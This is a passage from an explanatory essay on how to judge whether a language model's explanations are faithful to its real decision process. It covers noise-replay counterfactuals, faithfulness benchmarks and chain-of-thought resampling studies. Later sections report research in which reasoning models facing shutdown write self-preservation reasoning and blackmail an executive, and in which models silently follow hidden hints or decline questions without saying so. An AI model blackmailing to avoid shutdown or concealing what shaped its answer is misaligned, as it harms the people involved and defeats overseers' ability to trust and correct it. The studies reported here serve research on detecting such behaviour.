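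### Four kinds of run

Suppose for now that each run has a definite answer under both prompts. There are then four kinds of run, and the two probabilities don't determine how common each kind is. For that we also need a coupling, which *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) defines as a joint distribution that gives each of two outcomes its correct probability. The table shows three couplings of the travel model's answers.

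| | Least switching | Independent answers | Most switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train with or without the fare line | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Train only with the line | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Train only without the line | 0 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Plane with or without the line | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Chance that a run ending in "train" would have switched | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

In every column, the first two rows add up to 0.7 and the first and third add up to 0.4. Let $a$ be the share of runs that recommend the train either way. The runs that need the fare line then have a share of $0.7 - a$, so the chance that the traveller's run would have switched to the plane is

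$$\frac{0.7 - a}{0.7}$$

The share $a$ can't exceed 0.4, because only 40 percent of runs recommend the train without the line. It can't be below 0.1, because 0.7 and 0.4 add up to 1.1, so the two shares must overlap by at least 0.1. The chance is therefore between 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 and 0.6/0.7 = 0.86. If the two answers are independent, $a$ is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the chance is 0.42/0.7 = 0.60.

If an answer has probability $p$ with the line and $q$ without it, the same reasoning puts the share of runs with that answer that would have switched between the larger of 0 and $(p-q)/p$ and the smaller of 1 and $(1-q)/p$. A big enough effect makes the coupling almost irrelevant. If deleting the line lowered the train's probability from 0.7 to 0.05, at least 93 percent of the runs that ended in "train" would have switched. If the probability stayed at 0.7, the share could still be anything from zero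 to 43 percent, with an equal number of runs switching the other way.

Ordinary software can produce both extremes. Suppose a decoder draws a number between 0 and 1 and goes through the options in a fixed order, returning "train" for numbers below 0.7 with the fare line and below 0.4 without it. If the number stays the same, removing the fare line changes the answer only when the number is between 0.4 and 0.7, which is 43 percent of the runs that gave "train". Now suppose the decoder first sorts the options from most to least probable. Without the fare line, the plane comes first, so the decoder returns "plane" for numbers below 0.6. The original run gave "train" for any number below 0.7, so 86 percent of those runs would have switched. Both decoders recommend the train equally often, so users couldn't tell them apart by how often they do so.

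### Replaying the noise

The best-known way to choose a coupling uses the Gumbel-max trick, which samples from a softmax by adding independent Gumbel noise to each option's score and picking the option with the highest total. We keep the noise from the original run, change the prompt, and see which option now has the highest total.

If the software did not record the noise, we have to infer it from the answer. Take the scores with the fare line to be 0.85 for the train and 0 for the plane. Ravfogel and colleagues use a procedure called hindsight Gumbel sampling, which has three steps:

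1. Draw the winning total. Whichever option wins, it has a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the scores, here 1.20. Suppose the draw is 1.5. The train won, so its noise was 1.5 − 0.85 = 0.65.
2. Draw the plane's total from its own Gumbel distribution, cut off at 1.5 because the plane lost. Suppose it is 0.4. The plane's score is 0, so its noise was also 0.4.
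3. Replace the scores with those for the prompt without the fare line, −0.41 and 0, and add the same noise. The train now has 0.24 and the plane 0.4, so this run would have recommended the plane.

If the second draw had been −0.2, the train would have won again. Over many repetitions of the procedure, the plane wins 43 percent of the time. With the fare line, the train wins if the plane's noise minus the train's is below 0.85, which has a probability of 0.7. Without the line, the train wins only if this difference is below −0.41, which has a probability of 0.4. The answer therefore switches to the plane if the difference is between −0.41 and 0.85, which has a probability of 0.3. Because the train won the original run, we know the difference was below 0.85, so the chance of a switch is 0.3/0.7.

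This is the lowest figure that any coupling allows, because the Gumbel method has a property called counterfactual stability. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, introduced it for evaluating decision policies. Suppose a run produced option $i$, and a change of prompt turns each probability $p$ into $p'$. Stability says that the run would not have produced $j$ instead if

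$$\frac{p'_i}{p_i} \geq \frac{p'_j}{p_j}$$

Under stability, an answer may change only to one whose probability rose by a larger factor, or fell by a smaller one. With two options, this means that deleting the fare line never changes a plane run into a train run, so every stable coupling gives 0.43. With three options, the decoder that goes through the options in a fixed order can violate stability. Suppose that deleting a line changes the probabilities of train, plane and coach from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. A random number of 0.65 then gives plane before the deletion and coach after it, even though the probabilities of plane and coach rose by the same factor.

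Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built the replay into the decoder. They store the state of the random number generator at every step, so the noise is known and the answer for a given run is a definite yes or no. In one demonstration, Llama 3 8B told a story about a Captain Lyra who finds treasure and loses everything she loves. When they changed her name to Maeve and replayed the noise, the next sentence was identical, but the story then diverged, ending with the captain reunited with a lost love. They also changed single words in answers to 2,000 questions. For both models they tested, the continuations were closer to the originals with replayed noise than with new noise.

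They then had Llama 3 8B invent census records and asked what each person's income would have been if their sex had been different. With the sex switched, income stayed the same or fell for most of the men and stayed the same or rose for most of the women, even though the generated men and women had the same median income. The average change in income would be the same under any coupling, but the share of people whose income would have fallen depends on the coupling used.

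Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompt. They edited GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, inferred the noise that had produced the original model's sentences, and reused it with the edited model. This narrow edit also changed unrelated sentences from 500 Wikipedia openings, with an edit distance of about 10 to 15 percent. In sentences about the Louvre, details other than the city changed too. In one, the founding date changed from 1308 to 1108 and the founder from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian.

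### What the replay takes for granted

Replaying the noise means treating the random utility reading of softmax as literally true. Each run then has a noise value for every token, including those it didn't choose, and therefore a complete ranking. The new prompt changes the scores but not the noise. The probabilities don't require any of this, just as they didn't determine which preferences go together in Fishburn's example. Ravfogel and colleagues recognise that other choices are possible and defend theirs mainly by pointing to the long use of Thurstone's model in research on decisions. That precedent supports using the noise to describe how often people choose each option, but it gives no reason to think that the noise on one occasion would have been the same with different options or a different prompt.

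Longer answers raise a further difficulty, because the noise is tied to a position in the text as well as to a token. Once one version of an answer has an extra word, the noise that helped to select a verb in the original may be added to the scores for a noun in the other version. Reusing the noise still makes the texts more alike on average, but it becomes hard to say why the two versions should count as answers on "the same occasion".

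In some applications, people want the counterfactual text to resemble the original. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a piece of student work so that it would earn a different score, while keeping it close to the original. The system replays the recorded noise with an adjustable strength, $\beta$. This is a sensible way to produce matched examples, but it doesn't show what the student or the model would have written, because the user chooses how similar the two texts should be by setting $\beta$.

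### Beckers's case for a fresh draw

In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2026) argues that the replay rests on a confused idea of what a language model is. He distinguishes a literal interpretation, an idealized one, and the one implicit in the Gumbel method.

The literal interpretation includes the deterministic procedure that generates the random numbers. Under it, there is a definite answer to whether the traveller's run would have switched, but that answer depends on details nobody cares about. Beckers imagines a model that takes its seed from the time of execution. Such a model might have answered a different prompt one way on Tuesday and another way on Wednesday.

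The idealized interpretation ignores how the software draws its tokens and treats each token as truly random, with the probabilities that the network computed. Beckers thinks this is what people normally mean by a language model, and points out that computer scientists interpret programs with random steps the same way. The Gumbel method falls between the literal and idealized interpretations. Like the literal interpretation, it includes the sampling mechanism in the causal model, but it replaces the actual mechanism with one chosen for its convenient properties and assumes that the language model stays the same.

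The idealized interpretation represents the model as a nondeterministic causal model. Observing one occasion then shows only how each random step turned out given its actual inputs. If a step would have had the same inputs in the imagined case, its outcome would be the same. If any of its inputs would have been different, the observed outcome gives no information about what the step would have produced, and we have to use the ordinary probabilities for the new inputs.

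His main theorem follows quickly. Every token depends on all the text before it, including the whole prompt. A change to the prompt therefore changes the inputs of every token in the answer, so nothing carries over. If $y$ is the actual answer to prompt $x$, and $x^*$ is the imagined prompt, then

$$P^*(y^* \mid y, x, x^*) = P(y^* \mid x^*)$$

The counterfactual probabilities are the same as those of a fresh run without the reason. For the traveller, the chance that her run would have recommended the plane is 0.60, the plane's ordinary probability when the prompt omits the fare line. Beckers stresses that the two probabilities still have different meanings, since one concerns what might have happened on a past occasion and the other what happens when someone uses the prompt without that line. But anyone with access to the model can estimate the number, even if the company that runs it reveals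 nothing about its decoder.

He contrasts this with a problem for deterministic models, using an example with one two-valued input and one two-valued output. A hidden variable determines whether the output copies the input, reverses it, or is fixed at either value, which gives the four kinds of run in the table above. Suppose the train's probability is 0.3 without the fare line and 0.6 with it, and a run without the line recommends the train. The probability that adding the line would have changed the answer can then be anything from zero to one, depending on the shares assigned to the four kinds of run. Beckers concludes that such counterfactuals are "entirely unbounded". This is correct here, but the full range is possible only if the train's two probabilities add up to no more than one. In the traveller's case they add up to 1.1, and her fare made the answer more likely, so the range is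 narrower.

Beckers also objects to counterfactual stability as a requirement on explanations. A good counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the prompt that would have produced a very different answer. Stability favours answers close to the original, so it makes such explanations harder to find than they should be. In his most extreme example, a model picks one of 1,000 values with equal probability, whatever the input. Stability implies that the model would certainly have picked the same value with a different input.

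The Gumbel method also goes beyond stability. Beckers uses an example from *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025), which we translate here into travel. A model recommends the train, plane and coach with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and on this run it recommends the plane. If the prompt had said that all flights were cancelled, the probabilities would have been 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Stability allows both the train and the coach. A fresh draw gives them probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, while replaying the Gumbel noise gives 0.35 and 0.65. Beckers sees nothing in the observed run that justifies moving probability from the train to the coach.

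### What defenders of the replay can reply

Defenders of stability can reply to the 1,000-value example with a case where stability gives the natural answer. Suppose the traveller deletes a stray comma from the prompt and the probabilities stay at 0.7 for the train and 0.3 for the plane. On Beckers's account, a run that recommended the train would have recommended the plane with probability 0.30 if the comma had been absent, but the run keeps its answer with certainty if nobody touches the prompt. It seems odd that a comma with no effect on the probabilities should matter so much. Beckers can answer that in a truly random process nothing would have forced the second draw to match the first. But then the 0.60 for the fare line also includes changes that have nothing to do with the fare, and we can assess the fare's contribution only by comparing distributions.

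A second reply is that answers about individual cases should average out to the known effect of the change, as Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) hold in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*. Any coupling satisfies this requirement, and so does a fresh draw. But Beckers also offers a version of his account for people who want stability, which restricts the fresh draw to the answers that stability allows, and this version can violate the requirement. In the travel example, both answers remain possible after "train", so the plane gets 0.60. After "plane", only the plane is possible. The average is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72, but without the fare line the model recommends the plane only 60 percent of the time. With two options, anyone who wants both stability and correct averages has to accept 0.43 as the probability of the plane after "train".

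The objection that stability hides good explanations also looks weaker in this example. Since 0.43 is the lowest possible figure, it is a cautious estimate of how often the fare made the difference. Beckers's suggested rule for finding explanations considers only answers that are very different from the original and at least as probable under their own prompt as the original was under its prompt. By that rule, the plane at 0.60 would not qualify as an alternative to the train at 0.70, so the fare would not explain the recommendation at all.

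The most important reply is that a fresh draw does not depend on what happened in the run. Recall the model that opens by discussing speed, price, comfort or emissions with probabilities 0.3, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, and recommends the plane only after discussing speed. Suppose that without the fare line these probabilities are 0.6, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.15, which again gives the train a probability of 0.4. If we treat the opening as a single draw and replay its Gumbel noise, a run that opened with price would have ended in "plane" with probability 0.62, compared with 0.31 for comfort and 0.33 for emissions. The average over all the train runs is still 0.43. So "because it is cheaper" is about twice as likely to be true of a run that discussed price as of one that discussed comfort or emissions, which seems right. A fresh draw gives 0.60 in all three cases.

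The exact figures again depend on Gumbel noise. Without a coupling, the chance that a run which opened with price would have ended in "plane" could be anything from zero to one. Under every coupling, however, at least four fifths of the runs that opened with price would have opened differently without the fare line, because the model opens with price in 25 percent of runs with the line and 5 percent without it. Some of them would have discussed comfort instead and recommended the train anyway. By the simple test, the fare would be irrelevant in those runs, although it led to the recommendation the traveller received by way of the discussion of price. A good definition of sample-level faithfulness should therefore also count a factor that produced the output through intermediate steps, provided that those steps influenced the answer.

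Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge Haugh and Singal's argument that the use of stability needs support from knowledge of the particular application, and that stability sometimes permits counterfactuals it was meant to exclude. Lally and colleagues more cautiously calculate bounds on the counterfactual probabilities, adding assumptions to narrow them. That approach seems better for the last draw in the travel example. Beckers is right that nothing in the network favours 0.43 over 0.86, and if the decoder's implementation does decide between them, the fact that decides it is unrelated to fares.

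### Counterfactuals about meanings

Pona and colleagues raise a different objection, that replaying the noise preserves tokens when people care about what the tokens mean. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. We want to know what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Replaying the noise makes the token "2" more likely, so the cautious agent becomes more likely to act recklessly.

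Their method adds a variable for the meaning of an action in its context, such as whether it is cautious or courageous. They infer the noise behind this variable from the observed action, then use that noise in the new situation to get a distribution over meanings there. They weight each available action by how well it fits those meanings. In the jungle, the cautious options become more probable, whatever numbers they have. The method needs only samples from the model, so it works without access to the logits.

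One experiment altered the internal activations of GPT2-XL so that it would write biographies of women instead of men, and checked whether the person kept the same profession. The most probable profession changed in 40 percent of cases with token-level replay and in 4 percent with the proposed method. Another experiment replaced the last token of a Reddit comment's opening and compared the emotion expressed in the rest. For GPT2-XL, the emotion changed in 32 percent of cases with token-level replay and 2 percent with the proposed method. For Llama 3.2 1B, it changed in 37 and 5 percent. Part of the improvement follows from the design, because the method uses the profession or emotion to carry information across, and the measure counts keeping it the same as success.

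This is a real improvement for the traveller, who doesn't care whether individual words would have stayed the same. Replaying tokens would mislead her if the original prompt labelled the train "1" and the changed prompt labelled the plane "1". But someone has to decide which features of the answer count as its meaning. If the variable records only the means of transport, the method treats a recommendation based on price like one based on comfort. If it also records the reason given, the method assumes that the stated reason should carry over, which is close to assuming that the reason is faithful. The method still needs an assumption about how the noise in one context relates to the noise in another.

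### Benchmarks that label single traces

Some benchmarks sort individual chains of thought into faithful and unfaithful ones, which presupposes that there is a fact of this kind about each run. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier work for showing only that chains of thought are often unfaithful, when a user wants to know whether a particular one is. They define the task as deciding whether a given trace reflects the model's internal reasoning process, but say there is no direct ground truth because nobody can observe that process.

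The labels come from people reading the traces. Four models answered questions on logic, facts, mathematics and biology. Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled each trace separately, then discussed the cases where they disagreed or had little confidence, and checked each other's labels. They discarded any case they could not resolve. Of 1,183 traces, they judged 389 unfaithful. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the four subjects, where 1 is perfect.

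One of the two main categories is post-hoc reasoning, in which the model makes up steps to justify an answer it had already settled on. Calling a trace post-hoc implies that the model would have given the same answer on that occasion even if the steps had been different. The annotators could not check this, so they relied on signs in the text, most commonly skipped steps and one-sided explanations. These signs may well be related to unfaithfulness, but a model can carry out a step without writing it down, and a smooth derivation may have had no influence on the answer. The high agreement means that the two experts read the traces in the same way, particularly after they had discussed the difficult ones.

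This also affects how we should interpret the scores of automatic detectors. Language models that judged the trace by reading it usually agreed best with the labels. On the logic questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, the best judge had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 77.7. Methods that altered the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed scored between 27.6 and 52.6. Shen and colleagues conclude that the judges are better detectors. But the judges may have done well because they did the same thing as the annotators, while the alterations tested something closer to causal influence. A sampled answer may also change for reasons unrelated to the alteration, which weakens those tests.

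In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) use an explicitly causal definition, under which a trace is faithful if the computation it describes produced the final answer. They too say that this can't be observed directly. They obtain labels either from expert review or by construction, for example by inserting a cue that decides the answer but isn't mentioned in the trace. Their collection has 14,996 traces from two models answering 750 questions under ten conditions.

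Labels by construction have a better basis, because the tester knows what she inserted. We can use the bounds from the travel example to work out how far such a label applies to a single trace. If a cue raises the probability of an answer from 0.1 to 0.95, then at least 89 percent of the runs that gave this answer would have given another one without the cue, whatever the coupling. The rest, up to 11 percent, might have given the same answer anyway. If the model would never give the answer without the cue, then all of the runs that gave it would have given a different one.

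Mohammad and colleagues also prove that a detector that only observes a model's responses to a set of tests can't distinguish a faithful mechanism from an unfaithful one if both respond identically to every test. They therefore built a detector, SIFT, that reads the model's internal activations. Activations can provide evidence about the reasoning that led to a pair of probabilities, but they can't show how the decoder's draw would have turned out under another prompt, because the draw happens after the network has finished.

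The paper reports, as its most prominent finding, that "sampling stochasticity" accounts for over 80 percent of the instability in detectors' verdicts. The term refers here to randomness from training the detectors several times with different seeds, not to sampling a language model's answers. The figure fits only one of the six detectors, at 82 percent, while the paper's own results give 27 to 30 percent for the other five. Even so, a user who relies on such a detector should know that a copy trained with another seed might have called the same trace unfaithful.

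## Can an explanation be faithful to a distribution of answers?

The traveller's two probabilities, 0.7 with the fare line and 0.4 without it, show how much the line changes what the model tends to recommend. This comparison doesn't require assuming a coupling, but it can't show whether the fare made the difference in her run. An explanation has distribution-level faithfulness if it describes such effects correctly. It cites the factors that change the probabilities, weights each in proportion to its effect, and leaves out factors that have none.

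The size of an effect depends on how we measure the distance between two distributions. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Without the fare line, the train's probability falls by 0.3 and the plane's rises by 0.3, so the distance is 0.3. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.6}\approx 0.18$$

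in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.19, because the divergence is not symmetrical.

Suppose deleting the flight time would move the probabilities by only 0.05, and deleting the traveller's name would not move them at all. Then the explanation "Mostly because of the fare, and slightly because of the flight time" would be about right, provided it also gave the correct direction for each effect. If a run ended in "plane", the model would still have to describe the low fare as favouring the train.

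### Do explanations mention what matters?

In 2023, Atanasova and colleagues proposed a counterfactual test that inserts a random word into a question. If the model's top answer changes and its new explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation fails. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, pointed out two weaknesses. A model can always pass by repeating the whole question as its explanation. The test also registers only changes in the top answer, so it counts an insertion that moves an answer from 49 to 51 percent as important, but not one that moves it from 1 to 49 percent.

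The correlational counterfactual test repeats the insertion many times and correlates the total variation distance with whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. The score is high only if explanations mention influential words more often than words with little effect. On common-sense questions, the largest Llama 2 model failed the older test in only 24 percent of cases, but the correlation was just 0.08 because its explanations mentioned most of the inserted words regardless of their effect. When the model judged whether one sentence followed from another, it failed the older test slightly more often, in 29 percent of cases, even though the correlation was higher, at 0.41.

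For a stochastic policy, this comparison is uneven because the effect is calculated from the probabilities of all the answers, while the explanation is a single text, which Siegel and colleagues generated greedily. When the model explained itself before answering, the answer probabilities were also conditional on one particular explanation. These conditional probabilities can differ greatly from the model's overall probabilities if its reasoning nearly determines its answer.

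In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models and replaced the distance between answer distributions with a yes or no for whether the top answer changed. The simpler correlation accounted for 92 percent of the variance in the original one, so the probabilities added little in these tests. This result may reflect the use of random insertions, which rarely change a model's predictions, more than it reflects the value of probabilities in general.

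Both correlations depend on what fraction of the insertions change the answer. Suppose a model's explanations mention 80 percent of the words that change its answer and 20 percent of the words that don't. The yes-or-no correlation is 0.60 if half of the insertions change the answer, but 0.31 if only one in twenty does. The 2025 paper therefore proposes a score that removes this dependence by measuring how well mentions distinguish words that change the answer from words that don't when the model writes explanations at different levels of detail. Larger and more capable models did better on every measure. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) still uses the correlation, adapted to models that read images.

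### How often does the model cite each concept?

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, sample the explanations as well as the answers, and change whole concepts instead of inserting words. The effect of a concept $C$ in a question $x$ is the average divergence between the answers to the altered question and the answers to the original:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{|C'|}\sum_{c'\in C'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big)$$

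Here $C'$ is the set of alternative values of the concept, and $x_{c\to c'}$ is the question with the value $c$ changed to $c'$. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation, across its concepts, between this quantity and how often the model's explanations imply that the concept influenced the answer.

In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and preferred the woman in 74 percent of 100 runs. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, 70 percent of the time. If these frequencies are treated as the true probabilities, the swap has an effect of about 0.42 nats, more than twice that of the traveller's fare. The explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender. Someone who read a single explanation could not have noticed gender's influence, because each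 one gave a sensible reason for the model's choice.

Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions designed to elicit social bias, sampling 50 responses to each version of a question. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 for faithfulness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. On 30 medical questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. GPT-4o sometimes declined to answer out of caution without saying so in its explanation. When asked whether a rich man or a low-income man was incompetent, it almost always declined to choose and said the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's incomes, the question was no less ambiguous, but GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help.

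The score only loosely captures the idea of citing factors in proportion to their effects. A correlation ignores scale, so a model could score 1 even if it cited its most influential concept in 4 percent of explanations and its least influential one in 2 percent. The divergence also measures the size of an effect but not its direction. If the travel model cited the low fare as a reason to fly, this method would still count the fare as correctly mentioned. Matton and colleagues call their effects individual, but they mean individual to a question, so every run of that question gets the same score.

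### Does the influence pass through the reasoning?

When a model reasons before it answers, researchers can also examine whether the prompt's influence passes through the written reasoning. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set three conditions for a prompt $P$, chain of thought $C$ and answer $A$:

- Sufficiency: the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the conditional entropy $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
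- Completeness: once we know the reasoning, the prompt tells us almost nothing more about the answer, so the mutual information $I(P; A \mid C)$ is close to zero.
- Necessity: altering the reasoning changes the answer.

To measure completeness, they stop the answer from drawing directly on the prompt and calculate how much the answer's probabilities change, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid C))$. They also calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the internal representations of the prompt and of the reasoning.

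The measures were tested on science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. According to four language model judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 percent. The entropy and sensitivity measures ranked the two models in the same order, but the divergence measure for necessity reversed it. The divergence measure for completeness also became unreliable when the model gave nearly all the probability to one answer. Comparing two models is a fairly weak test, since a useless measure would rank them correctly half the time.

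Jia and colleagues also changed how reward training updates a model, so that only the reasoning tokens contributed directly to the update. In one experiment, they trained models on mathematics without hints and then tested them with wrong hints. Models trained this way still followed the hints, but when they did, their reasoning now reflected the hint in some way about 90 percent of the time.

Completeness doesn't guarantee disclosure. In the travel model that opens with speed, price, comfort or emissions, the opening determines the answer, so once we know the opening, the prompt doesn't help us predict it. But the fare line lowers the probability of opening with speed from 0.6 to 0.3. A run may therefore discuss comfort because of the fare line, never mention fares, and still meet the completeness condition.

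Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look at the links between reasoning steps. A language model first identifies the earlier steps $\sigma_i$ that logically support each step $A_i$. Given the prompt, the information that all the earlier steps provide about $A_i$ then splits into two parts:

$$I(A_i;\text{earlier steps}) = I(A_i;\sigma_i) + I(A_i;\text{other earlier steps}\mid\sigma_i)$$

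The last term is dependence that the written logic doesn't account for. The unfaithfulness score is this term's share of the total dependence, summed over all the steps and the final answer. The second dimension, efficiency, is the share of the total dependence that belongs to steps leading to the answer rather than to side branches.

To test the score, Liu and colleagues told a Qwen model that an expert considered its original answer correct, and instructed it not to reveal that it had been told. On a set of mathematics problems, unfaithfulness at the answer step rose from 3.1 to 5.0 percent. When they secretly gave it an outline of the reasoning instead, the score for the whole response rose from 26.0 to 32.8 percent on questions that combine several facts, but only from 17.7 to 18.9 percent on the mathematics problems. Less faithful answers tended to be more uncertain, but they were not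 consistently more likely to be wrong.

They also score individual responses, but even these scores are calculated from the model's probabilities at each point in the response. Averaged over many responses, the components of these scores equal the population quantities, though the average of the final ratios need not equal the population ratio.

### Consistent steps and causal steps

A simpler approach checks only whether the written steps fit together. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) contrast this consistency-based definition with an intervention-based one in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* They trained small models on arithmetic modulo 97, with chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. Under the consistency-based definition, a chain is faithful if the middle step and the answer are both correct. To test faithfulness under the intervention-based definition,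 they replaced the 18 in the middle step with a random number and checked whether the answer followed the altered step or the original problem.

Two models can produce identical correct chains even though one calculates the answer from the middle step and the other ignores it, and only the intervention distinguishes them. Wang and colleagues found that models learned to use the middle step when their training data contained few errors, but skipped it when errors in that step passed a critical level. The consistency-based definition can also be too strict, since it classifies a chain with a wrong step and a wrong answer as unfaithful even if the model calculated the answer from what it wrote.

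Consistency is attractive because we can check it in a single sampled text. An intervention shows how the answer probabilities respond to a change, so it gives evidence about the distribution of answers even if the tester starts from one chain of thought.

### Is one chain of thought enough?

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single chain of thought is inadequate evidence of why a reasoning model did something. The chain is sampled, so it is one of many the model could have produced. A striking sentence in it may have made no difference, because the model would usually have reached the same decision without it.

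Their method keeps the text before a sentence $S_i$ and generates the rest again many times. Some of the new texts will have a sentence $T_i$ in that position with a different meaning. The importance of $S_i$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

where $p(A)$ is the distribution of outcomes with the original sentence in place and $A'$ is the outcome after resampling.

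They applied this to a scenario where a model that handles a company's email learns that it will soon be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations from every sentence at a temperature of 0.7. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

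At first, every type of sentence seemed about equally important. One problem was that models often restate a deleted idea later. Macar and colleagues therefore look for the closest match to the deleted sentence in the new text and, if it is similar enough, resample again from there. They call the number of rounds before the idea disappears its resilience. They then recalculate each sentence's importance using only continuations in which its idea never returns.

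Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", usually disappeared within one to four rounds. Removing them completely changed the distribution of outcomes by only 0.001 to 0.003. If these figures are in nats, Pinsker's inequality implies that at most 4 percentage points of probability moved, whereas the fare line moves 30 points. Sentences that formed a plan were harder to remove and had larger effects.

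This is good evidence that the decision seldom depended on those sentences, but weaker evidence that self-preservation played no part in it. Macar and colleagues deleted the model's statements about survival but left the news of the shutdown in the prompt. That is like deleting "the train is cheap" from the reasoning while leaving the fare in the prompt. To test whether the fare matters, we have to delete the fare itself. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues distinguished explanatory faithfulness, which requires an explanation to reflect how the model decided, from causal faithfulness, which also requires the decision to depend on the written reasoning. A statement about survival could accurately report an influence on the decision even if writing it down changed nothing. Macar and colleagues present a null finding and don't treat it as definitive.

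They also compared two ways of adding a sentence, such as one expressing doubt. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other contexts barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences the model itself had produced at that point, which the researchers selected for the same meaning, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Tests that insert artificial text may therefore underestimate how much a model relies on its reasoning.

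### Influences that the reasoning never mentions

*Thought Branches* also traces how a hidden hint affects an answer. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B answered each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint towards a wrong option and 100 times without it. The researchers kept 40 questions where the hint raised the probability of that option by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied its first sentence, first two sentences and so on into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 answers each time.

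The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as Macar and colleagues copied more sentences from the hinted reasoning into a prompt without the hint. No single sentence accounted for the rise, and the model didn't reject the borrowed reasoning even though it had never seen the hint. They call this "nudged reasoning" and contrast it with inventing a justification for an answer already chosen. The gradual rise is not conclusive, because copying more of any text that ends in option B tends to make B more likely. But the hint also changed how the model reasoned. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30 percent less often with the hint.

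The résumé experiment applies the same idea to hiring. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview applicants for an information technology job. The résumés came with names typical of Black or white women or men. The researchers chose eight prompts where the decision varied between runs, with an average interview rate of 46 percent, and generated 500 chains of thought for each résumé and name. They resampled once from each sentence, grouped sentences with similar meanings, and calculated the average effect of each group:

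$$\mathrm{Effect}(C)=\mathbb{E}_{s_i\in C}\big[p(\text{yes}\mid \text{text up to and including } s_i)-p(\text{yes}\mid \text{text before } s_i)\big]$$

Sentences describing the applicant as overqualified strongly reduced the chance of an interview. Surprisingly, some sentences that mentioned skills unrelated to the job, such as speaking both English and Spanish, did too. Sentences that helped an applicant appeared somewhat more often for Black women than for white men (a correlation of 0.25). On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5 percent of the names' effect, although the statistical test was significant for only five of the eight résumés.

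"Overqualified" could therefore be a true account of what lowered one applicant's chances, yet omit that her name affected how likely the model was to mention overqualification. Nobody could discover the name's effect from the model's single chain of thought about her, which supports the claim that we need many chains of thought.

### Effects that cancel

An average over many runs can also hide what happens in each one. Suppose the fare line describes the cheap ticket as non-refundable. The travel model discusses the traveller's budget in half its runs and whether her plans might change in the other half, and the line doesn't affect which topic comes up.

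| Topic discussed | Share of runs | Train without the line | Train with the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Possible change of plans | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| All runs | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The line has no effect on the overall probabilities. A measure that compares only overall probabilities would therefore label "because it is cheaper" unfaithful in every run, even though the line raised the train's probability by 0.3 in the runs that discussed the budget. Similarly, in the résumé experiment, a sentence that raises one applicant's chances by 0.2 and lowers another's by 0.2 would have an average effect of zero. The importance scores in the blackmail experiment are never negative, so they can't cancel between chains of thought, but opposite effects can still cancel among the continuations of a single chain.

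Conditioning on the reasoning written before the answer recovers the effect in the table, but by itself it can remove other effects. In the model with four openings, deleting the line while holding the opening fixed changes nothing, because the line only influenced which opening the model wrote.

We can count both kinds of influence by comparing the distributions of reasoning and answer together. The chain rule for divergence gives

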